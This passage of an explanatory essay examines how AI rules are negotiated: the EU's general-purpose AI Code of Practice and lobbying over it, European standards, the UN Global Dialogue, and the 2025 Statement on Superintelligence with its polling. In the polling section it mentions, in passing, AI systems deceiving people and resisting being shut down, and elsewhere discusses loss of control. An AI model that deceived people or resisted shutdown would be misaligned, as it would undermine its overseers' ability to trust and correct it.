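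Broad agreement therefore matters most for the fixed rules, because people who dislike them can't switch them off. But OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the fixed rules. OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because many of these rules exist to prevent catastrophes and serious physical harm, and a mistake in them could be much worse than a badly chosen tone. The same risk would justify asking more of the public than a quick ranking of four answers. For example, a citizens' assembly could be given time to hear from safety researchers before it proposes a change.

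## Rules negotiated by companies, governments and civil society

When a developer consults the public about its own model, neither it nor its competitors have to follow the results. A rule for the whole industry requires rival companies to cooperate and usually needs a government's authority. One way to write such a rule is through a *multistakeholder process*, in which companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups negotiate the text together.

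A convener, often a government department, first decides who may take part. A small group then writes a draft. Participants comment on it, the drafters accept some comments and reject others, and the cycle repeats until the convener declares the text final. A body with the necessary authority then adopts it, and somebody has to check whether the parties comply.

Suppose a safety group wants outsiders to test every new model, while the developers want to do the testing themselves. The drafters might require outside testing unless a developer can show that its own testers are equally good. Both sides can accept this wording, but it only postpones their disagreement, since somebody must still decide what "equally good" means. Drafters have a lot of influence in such a process because hundreds of participants can't compose a paragraph together, so they mostly react to wording the drafters have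 chosen.

### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

The European Union used this method for its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also control "systemic" risks. The Act leaves much of the detail to the Code.

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission (the EU's executive), convened the drafting. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code. They ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the risks of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), over 1,000 stakeholders gave input. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, missed the 2 May deadline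 and delivered the final text on 10 July.

Participants did not all have the same access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that nearly 400 organisations were approved. The companies that make the models, just over 30 in all, could also attend separate workshops with the working group chairs. Nearly half of them were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Insiders said the other participants never received the workshop minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

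Everyone else attended working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings they could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later to find possible allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled that by then the organisers were saying only minor changes were possible.

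Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers. Developers were indeed outnumbered, making up about 8 per cent of the approved organisations. But they had less need of numbers because they could question the drafters directly, while other participants had to compete for a place among ten questions.

A Commission spokesman, quoted in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), responded that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model providers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, calling the arrangement a possible compromise. The Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, but the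 Commission included it while giving developers direct access.

A second complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the consultants collected questions and summarised written comments for the drafters. This role matters because few drafters can read every comment from hundreds of organisations, so most depend on the summaries. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the lead consultancy, Wavestone, won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in 2024, the year the drafting began. The campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, thought such ties were politically problematic but not automatically a conflict of interest.

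Access narrowed further at the end. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had shown the latest version only to a few leading US companies. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he knew the institution well, but the article argues for a stricter Code and is not a neutral account.

### What changed between the drafts

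The safety chapter's list of risks was one of the most disputed parts of the text, because it determined what developers would have to test for. The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which developers had to assess and reduce, and additional ones, which they could choose to consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the mandatory list. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for it to be removed from that list, according to lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft moved it to the optional list. The copyright chapter also became less strict.

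| Subject | Earlier drafts | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers must assess and reduce the risk | Developers consider it if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Datasets bought or borrowed from others | Carry out copyright checks | Make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
| Copyright infringement by the model | Prohibit infringing uses | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

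The companies had a legal argument for the first of these changes. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, but a much simpler program can discriminate against thousands of job applicants. The Code was meant only to explain the Act. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the final text as guidance for meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones". But the Act's definition also covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, which would include the harm done if thousands of employers screened applicants with the same biased model.

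The final safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, though developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. The European Commission's July 2026 summary of the Act's requirements, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists threats to fundamental rights alongside these four. If the Commission follows that list when it enforces the Act, it could restore some of what the third draft removed.

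Other parts of the chapter are demanding but unclear. The chapter requires each developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. More than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still interpreting this commitment, based on its ordinary meaning, its context in EU law and its purpose, and it added a detailed checklist for companies. Negotiators can leave a phrase open to reach agreement, but someone else must later decide what it means, usually with far fewer participants.

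### Signatures and legal force

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act either way. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission focuses on checking whether it follows the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories could also expect smaller fines. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025), so signatories don't get immunity.

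Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the first signatories. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI calling the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

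The European Commission listed 28 signatories besides xAI in April 2026 and 21 by September. All the large developers stayed. Eight little-known firms, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, disappeared from the list, and one new firm joined. Neither list includes Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Apple is also missing, although it was reportedly invited to the developers' workshops.

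The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €100 billion would be €3 billion. Providers of models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2027 to comply.

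The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. So the Code influences even companies that rejected it, because regulators use its chapters as a guide to compliance.

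Mistakes in a negotiated text can be hard to correct. A member of the European Parliament noticed that the Act requires developers to record the energy their models use, while the Code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Treating a compromise as a package is practical, because a party that gave way on one clause to win another will object if somebody reopens only the second. But a gap between the Code and the law may then survive because nobody has the power to fix it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman closed the inquiry in October, encouraging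 the Commission but not ordering it to change the text.

### Technical standards

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its rules for these systems rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules.

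Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. Its experts work by consensus, similar to the "rough consensus" of internet engineers. Outsiders can object when a draft is finished. A disability charity in Lyon, for example, could send comments through the French standards body during the public enquiry. National members then vote on the text, and the Commission checks it against the law. After publication, an EU country or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then restrict the standard or withdraw its approval.

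The Commission's check has had some effect. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission says it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as a way of meeting one of the Act's requirements. "Risk" meant different things in the standard and the Act. A system that protects a company from risks to itself could satisfy a business standard while doing little for the people the law is meant to protect.

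Writing a standard can take years, and participants need to know both the technology and the conventions of standards writing. The EU tries to make taking part easier with grants. Each year it gives an average of €1.65 million to a small-business organisation, €1.37 million to a consumer body, €833,000 to an environmental coalition and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. The total, about €4.2 million, covers work on all kinds of standards, not only those for AI.

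The money has had some effect. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, the trade unions lead a group on making the committee more inclusive, and consumer experts attend all the working groups. But the environmental coalition seems mostly to monitor the work on AI without joining the technical discussions. All four organisations still find the length and cost of the process a problem.

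Outsiders cannot tell how much influence companies have on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory says that large technology firms dominate it, while the Commission cites an internal questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The committee's minutes are closed, and its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot check whether an "independent" is a retired engineer or a consultant to a technology company. The Commission opposes applying its usual conflict-of-interest rules because these would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. But experts could be required to declare their interests without being excluded.

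In its decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, noting that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. But it encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Ombudsman's earlier letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, explains why the closed minutes matter. The EU's highest court has ruled that the public must have access to approved standards because they form part of EU law, but it has not decided whether the public may also see how they were developed.

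The work ran very late. The Commission had not yet approved any harmonised standards under the AI Act when it wrote its reply, more than four and a half years after the committee began. Consensus probably explains only part of the delay. The committee was writing standards for a new technology, and the Commission issued its first request before the Act was final, then replaced it in 2025. A review that February found problems with the level of detail in the drafts and with how they fitted together.

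The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A major reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready. The original date gave companies an incentive to finish them, because otherwise they would have faced the law without clear instructions. Until the new dates, a company that dislikes a draft standard loses less by continuing to argue about it.

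### The UN Global Dialogue

EU rules apply only to companies that do business in Europe. The United Nations has tried to include everyone through its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the dialogue's purpose as discussing international cooperation and sharing "best practices and lessons learned". The meeting was not meant to produce a binding agreement.

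CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Either way, far more people could attend than could speak. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours for their high-level plenary and other stakeholders one hour. Divided equally, that would have allowed 44 seconds for each of the 163 delegations and less than four seconds for each of 1,000 organisations.

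Smaller sessions on particular themes gave some outsiders a larger role. The organisers invited both governments and stakeholders to apply to co-chair them, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, co-led the session on safe and trustworthy AI. Before the meeting, Finlay wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that she hoped it would end in a shared commitment to building scientific consensus, starting from the work of the UN's new scientific panel.

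The main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records themes on which the discussions converged, such as narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, protecting children and human rights, and continuing to cooperate. Since states don't negotiate or vote on a chairs' summary, the co-chairs can report agreement on points that no government has formally accepted. This avoided a fight over wording, but the summary doesn't require any country to change its behaviour.

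The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had met a few weeks earlier. Their commitments included designing AI systems to suit a user's age and coordinating action against AI-generated images of child abuse, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. These commitments are more specific than most of the UN's themes. A smaller group of similar countries can probably agree on details more easily, though few governments want to appear reluctant to protect children.

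Campaigners wanted ordinary people to have a place in Geneva beside the diplomats and organisations. The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI formed at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives* reports that the coalition planned local discussions and a worldwide deliberative poll with 10,000 people from more than 100 countries, and that its supporters included the UN and several governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign, which the coalition backs, wants such discussions to feed into the Dialogue.

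The campaign launched a white paper around the Geneva meeting and held events there. On 31 July it published recommendations for supporting a citizens' track at the next Dialogue, which suggests that the first had not created one. By September it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. The campaign had gained attention and allies, but apparently no formal way to bring citizens' discussions onto the governments' agenda.

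### The Paris declaration

States negotiated a declaration at the Paris summit where the coalition formed, calling for AI to be inclusive, safe and sustainable. About 60 countries signed it, including France, China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. This was a step back from the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where both had signed a declaration on AI risks together with China.

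The two governments seem to have wanted different things. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that European regulation could "kill" the technology. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Softer wording might have made the text more acceptable to the Americans, but it would have given the British more reason to object.

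The declaration also imposed no legal duties, so the two countries lost little by refusing to sign it. A few months later Meta refused to sign the EU Code, which was also voluntary, but it still had to obey the AI Act on which the Code is based. In *Global Consensus on AI is Fragmented. PAI has a Plan*, Partnership on AI considers broad consensus elusive despite the series of summits and suggests technical standards and regional partnerships as alternatives. But standards can be slow to develop even when a single legal system requires them, as Europe's experience shows.

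### Capture by the best-funded participants

*Capture* happens when the parties a rule is meant to control shape it to suit themselves. The EU Code provides evidence of this. Developers had better access, two of them asked for the same change in the same words, and the next draft included it. The campaigners' report relies partly on anonymous insiders, but the lobbying papers and the drafts support its account of the discrimination clause.

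Showing that access caused the change is harder. The drafters may have found the legal argument convincing, and might have been equally convinced had they heard it in an open meeting. Developers also didn't get everything they wanted. Even after the revisions, xAI rejected two of the three chapters and Meta rejected the whole Code. Nemitz and Oueslati would discount such protests. They point out that Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. A company may protest loudly against a rule it can tolerate, so neither its complaints nor its signature is good evidence of how strict the rule is.

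Money probably matters most because it pays for staff time. Civil society groups often relied on one or two people to follow the entire Code, while a large company could assign a lawyer to each chapter. When a draft arrived without warning and comments were due soon afterwards, only the company could prepare a full response. Longer deadlines and grants would reduce this disadvantage. Publishing the minutes of private workshops would also help, because small groups could then reply to the developers' arguments without attending.

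### Texts weakened until everyone can sign

The second worry is that negotiators will keep removing obligations until nobody has a reason to refuse to sign. A representative of a civil society group told Corporate Europe Observatory that if the big developers didn't sign the Code, "it's going to be a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that measuring success by signatures let companies use the threat of not signing throughout the drafting. The phrase "reasonable efforts" may be one result, since it is much easier for a rights holder to prove that a company did no copyright checks than to prove that its efforts were unreasonable.

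Drafters can also win signatures without weakening a text, by letting companies sign parts of it. The Code is divided into chapters, and the Commission let xAI sign only the one on safety. If companies had been required to accept the whole Code, the drafters might have had to choose between losing xAI and weakening the copyright rules for everybody. The disadvantage is that a company can choose the chapters it finds easiest to follow, which is acceptable only if the law still covers the subjects it leaves out.

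The law can also reduce the need for companies' signatures. The Commission can give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU, and Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to consider doing so with or without the companies' agreement. Threatening to refuse would then give companies much less leverage. The organisers of the UN and Paris summit agreements had no equivalent power, so they could win a reluctant state's support only by persuading it or asking less of it. In September 2026 Meta and xAI signed a four-point White House plan for AI safety, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as part of a self-regulatory framework. Companies that turn down a detailed European text may accept a shorter one with no law behind it, although they could also have signed the White House plan to please their own government.

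### Leaving powerful parties out

Defenders of a large role for developers and major states reply that an excluded party can block or ignore a rule, and this threat is realistic. While the Code was still in draft, the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to it, and President Trump threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. A declaration on AI without the United States omits the country where most of the leading developers are based. Developers also know things about their models that no regulator or charity can easily find out, so rules written without their help may require tests that don't work.

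This is a good argument for listening to developers, but it doesn't justify every advantage they had. The chairs could have questioned them in workshops that other participants could watch, with a closed session for trade secrets. Developers could have explained how their models work without seeing the last version before everyone else. Since the Act binds any company that wants to sell in Europe, the Commission could have done without some signatures.

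Groups without power can't make a comparable threat. When Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, walked out of the drafting, the process continued, whereas a walkout by Google would have caused a crisis for the drafters. Other groups stayed because they feared that leaving would make the Code even weaker, though their presence helped the Commission present it as the work of over 1,000 stakeholders. A process that seeks everyone's agreement therefore tends to concede the most to the parties that can do the most damage by leaving, unless its decision rule also counts the objections of parties whose departure would do little damage.

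## Scientific consensus and public consent as conditions for superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, addresses whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, whereas the EU Code and the UN Dialogue address how companies build and use advanced AI. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the project has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which is a single sentence and defines neither condition.

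### Who signed the Statement

The organiser, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from powerful technologies. On launch day, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named AI pioneer Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon as signatories. Others included Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

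The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month, according to its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By then the signatories included eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A later FLI count, from some time after March 2026, was 134,015, so nearly half of those signatures came in the first ten days or so.

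The signatories are about one in 60,000 people worldwide, and an open letter gives opponents no way to sign against it, so the count is little evidence of whether the public consents. FLI's stated aim was more modest: to make it widely known that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

In March 2023, FLI called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety published one sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The 2025 Statement goes further than the May sentence by asking for a prohibition, but only on superintelligence. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures.

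### What scientists would have to agree on

The wording requires consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is a prediction about a project and the people running it. Two scientists might agree that a method is safe if followed but disagree about whether a company in a hurry would follow it.

They would also need to know which systems count. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, while the note above the Statement uses *essentially all*. An AI that outperforms all humans at two thirds of these tasks would be superintelligent under Hardin's definition, but a prohibition based on the note's definition would permit it.

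A requirement for consensus must also specify how much agreement is enough. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and the other ten put it at 20 per cent. Nine in ten agree that the risk is tiny, yet the average estimate is about 2 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the ten dissenters. A simple count would ignore those ten, whereas internet engineers, who work by rough consensus, would ask whether anyone had answered their objections.

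Researchers do not yet agree even on the size of the danger. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

### How the IPCC reaches agreed findings

The usual model for turning scattered research into an agreed finding is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Bommasani (2025) describes its procedure in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau then picks the authors for their knowledge while balancing regions, disciplines, institutions and the sexes. The authors divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit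 it.

Each group meets repeatedly and argues until its members agree, without voting. Where they can't agree, they set out the competing interpretations or state their uncertainty in fixed terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. Outside reviewers comment on the drafts over several rounds.

Governments are involved again at the end of an IPCC assessment, when representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The whole cycle takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss later. But politics can affect the wording, and critics have accused the IPCC of making optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. In an assessment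 of superintelligence, a government whose companies were ahead might want softer language about danger, while one whose companies were behind might refuse to approve any finding of safety.

The IPCC's fixed terms also show a gap in the Statement. Even if every expert in the world agreed that a planned superintelligence would "very likely" remain under control, that perfect scientific consensus would leave up to a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Scientists alone should not decide whether that chance is small enough.

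### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do for AI policy some of what the IPCC does for climate policy. AI researchers produce plenty of evidence, and a few bodies summarise it, but Bommasani thinks nobody has an established way to form a consensus from it. NeurIPS can bring the field together, since more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and scientists respect the conference.

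The proposal borrows the IPCC's idea that a consensus must be both legitimate and credible. It is legitimate if the participants are experts and other experts can easily join. It is credible if it rests on evidence and nobody has pressured the participants. Bommasani also admires the IPCC's habit of recording dissent instead of forcing agreement, and suggests that NeurIPS start with small pilots that prominently feature debate and uncertainty.

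A conference could probably work faster than 195 governments, but no government would have committed itself to the result. A bigger difficulty is that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, and many attendees work in it. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That seems optimistic for a judgment on superintelligence. A conference can easily stop someone from reviewing a colleague's paper, but if it excluded everyone with a financial interest in whether AI development continues, it would lose many of the people who understand the systems best.

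Bommasani also warns that parallel efforts can split a consensus. Pouget and colleagues recommend two bodies, a slow UN one that closely involves governments and a faster, independent one on advanced AI, because no single organisation can be quick, rigorous and inclusive at once. These positions are compatible if the bodies only summarise evidence. If either could lift a prohibition, developers would take their case to whichever was easier to convince.

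### What existing bodies can certify

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an IPCC report on AI. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Bengio led 96 experts in writing the first full edition, and a second edition followed in February 2026. Bommasani considers it the best available synthesis of the evidence and wants it to remain a synthesis, without also trying to form consensus. Governments can use it to see which claims are well supported and where experts disagree.

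A government can't use the International AI Safety Report to establish that a particular company's next system is safe. Pouget and colleagues point out that the first edition's writers relied on published sources and had no means of using classified or proprietary data. The most important evidence about a superintelligence project would be held by the company running it. The chair also had full editorial control, which makes the text clearer but weakens its claim to represent everyone's views. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel recorded a dissent about the interim version, calling its tone "excessively negative".

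The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members who serve as individuals. It publishes summaries of evidence relevant to policy but does not recommend policies. The panel could report whether there is an agreed method of controlling superintelligence, but it has no power to inspect laboratories, and recommending that a prohibition be lifted would be outside its mandate.

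The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities covers what to research, rather than the conditions for building superintelligence. Researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on three areas of study: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Rivals can agree on such a list fairly easily because all of them gain from the answers and none has to stop building anything.

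Researchers can agree on what to study without agreeing that a system is safe. If engineers agree that a bridge design needs a wind-tunnel test, that suggests they don't yet know whether the bridge will stand. Similarly, a long agreed list of open problems in controlling AI is evidence that the Statement's scientific condition has not been met.

### What the polls show about public buy-in

FLI released a poll with the Statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that some companies intend to build such systems, that proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme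 risks. They then rated lists of benefits and risks, and said how development should proceed.

The headline figure of 64 per cent support for the Statement's position combines two answers, neither of which mentions public consent. Thirty per cent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which goes further than the Statement. The other 34 per cent would allow it once somebody had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe.

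In its press release, FLI contrasts this with 5 per cent who support the "status quo of unregulated development", and its president, Max Tegmark, concludes that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) shows that the 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible". But Bryson Gillette classed 16 per cent as "bought in", and the other 11 per cent apparently chose development through normal business processes, which also fairly describes what companies do now. Another 16 per cent were ambiguous. Support for the status quo was low, but it may have been three times the headline figure.

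Respondents could also support policies that don't fit together. Seventy-three per cent favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent favoured an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent favoured both. They may have preferred either one to the present situation. Among people who knew more about what AI can already do, 72 per cent were opposed, compared with 49 per cent of those who knew least. However, respondents got credit on the test for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who follow warnings about AI would have tended to score well.

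Pollsters asked related questions in several 2026 surveys. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey by a research group that studies public opinion on advanced AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey by a university with no stake in the Statement. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers another survey by Bryson Gillette, which makes the result less independent of FLI's. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation.

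| Source | Respondents | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control over it | 82% |
| Mousicos, September | 1,000 registered voters | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | US adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
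| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | US adults | Slow down | 47% |
| Fortune, October | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when given no alternative. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, and fewer than a third of respondents chose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference for slowing over stopping in September 2026. But Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", and some people who want to slow those down may still want to prohibit superintelligence.

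So the polls are fairly strong evidence that Americans have not consented to superintelligence, and weaker evidence that they want the prohibition in the Statement. They provide no evidence about the other 96 per cent of humanity.

### What a referendum or an assembly would add

Polls can show that public buy-in is missing, but they would be a poor way to establish that it exists. A pollster can shift the result by 20 points by changing the options, and respondents know that their answers won't decide anything.

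A referendum fixes its wording and decision rule in advance and gives every adult a vote. It also gives both sides a reason to campaign, so voters hear more than a paragraph of description. "Strong" buy-in could have a definite meaning. Switzerland, for example, changes its constitution only if a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons agree. An international version might require a majority of all voters and majorities in most countries, so that a few populous countries couldn't consent on behalf of the rest. But nobody has held a worldwide referendum, and many governments would not allow a free vote on this question.

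A referendum also reduces the question to yes or no. In FLI's poll, 67 per cent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. A voter who believes both would still have to vote for or against. Members of a citizens' assembly could instead work out what they would want in exchange for accepting some risk, such as a share in the benefits or a right to halt the project.

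A citizens' assembly and a referendum can work in sequence. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens studied the constitutional ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing it. A parliamentary committee reviewed the recommendations, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban. The referendum showed that change had support beyond the assembly's members.

### Dividing the work between assemblies and experts

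If assemblies settle questions of value and specialists settle technical ones, an assembly would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would determine whether a control mechanism works. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate divided questions similarly in 2019 and 2020. Its 150 members discussed which measures would fairly meet a given target for cutting emissions, and did not vote on climate science.

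Before any developer applied to build superintelligence, an assembly might announce that it would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. A scientific panel would then estimate the risk of a particular project, and officials would compare that estimate with the limit. A later assembly could review whether the officials had kept to it.

In practice, the panel might report a wide range of risk, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500. The project would pass on the low estimate and fail badly on the high one. Which estimate to use depends on how cautious to be when experts are unsure. The assembly should decide that in advance, because otherwise the panel will decide it without anyone noticing. Defining "controllably" also involves a question of values. Engineers can test whether a system obeys a command to shut down, but citizens should decide whether that command comes from a company,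 a president or an international body.

Some of the public may prefer to delegate more than this. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents favoured international scientific organisations and national regulators over technology companies. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found little agreement among American voters about who should regulate AI, although eight in ten wanted a careful approach.

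### What happens when people still disagree

Suppose that in a few years 70 per cent of experts think a planned superintelligence is safe, and 55 per cent of the public want it. Under the prohibition, 70 per cent would probably not count as broad scientific consensus, nor 55 per cent as strong public buy-in, so nobody could build it. Without a prohibition, the developer would need no one's permission and would go ahead. Opinion is the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether development is prohibited or allowed by default.

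At present, people who fear superintelligence have to convince governments to act. Under a prohibition, developers would have to convince scientists and the public instead. That would give them a strong reason to fund safety research, but also a reason to pay for sympathetic scientists and advertising.

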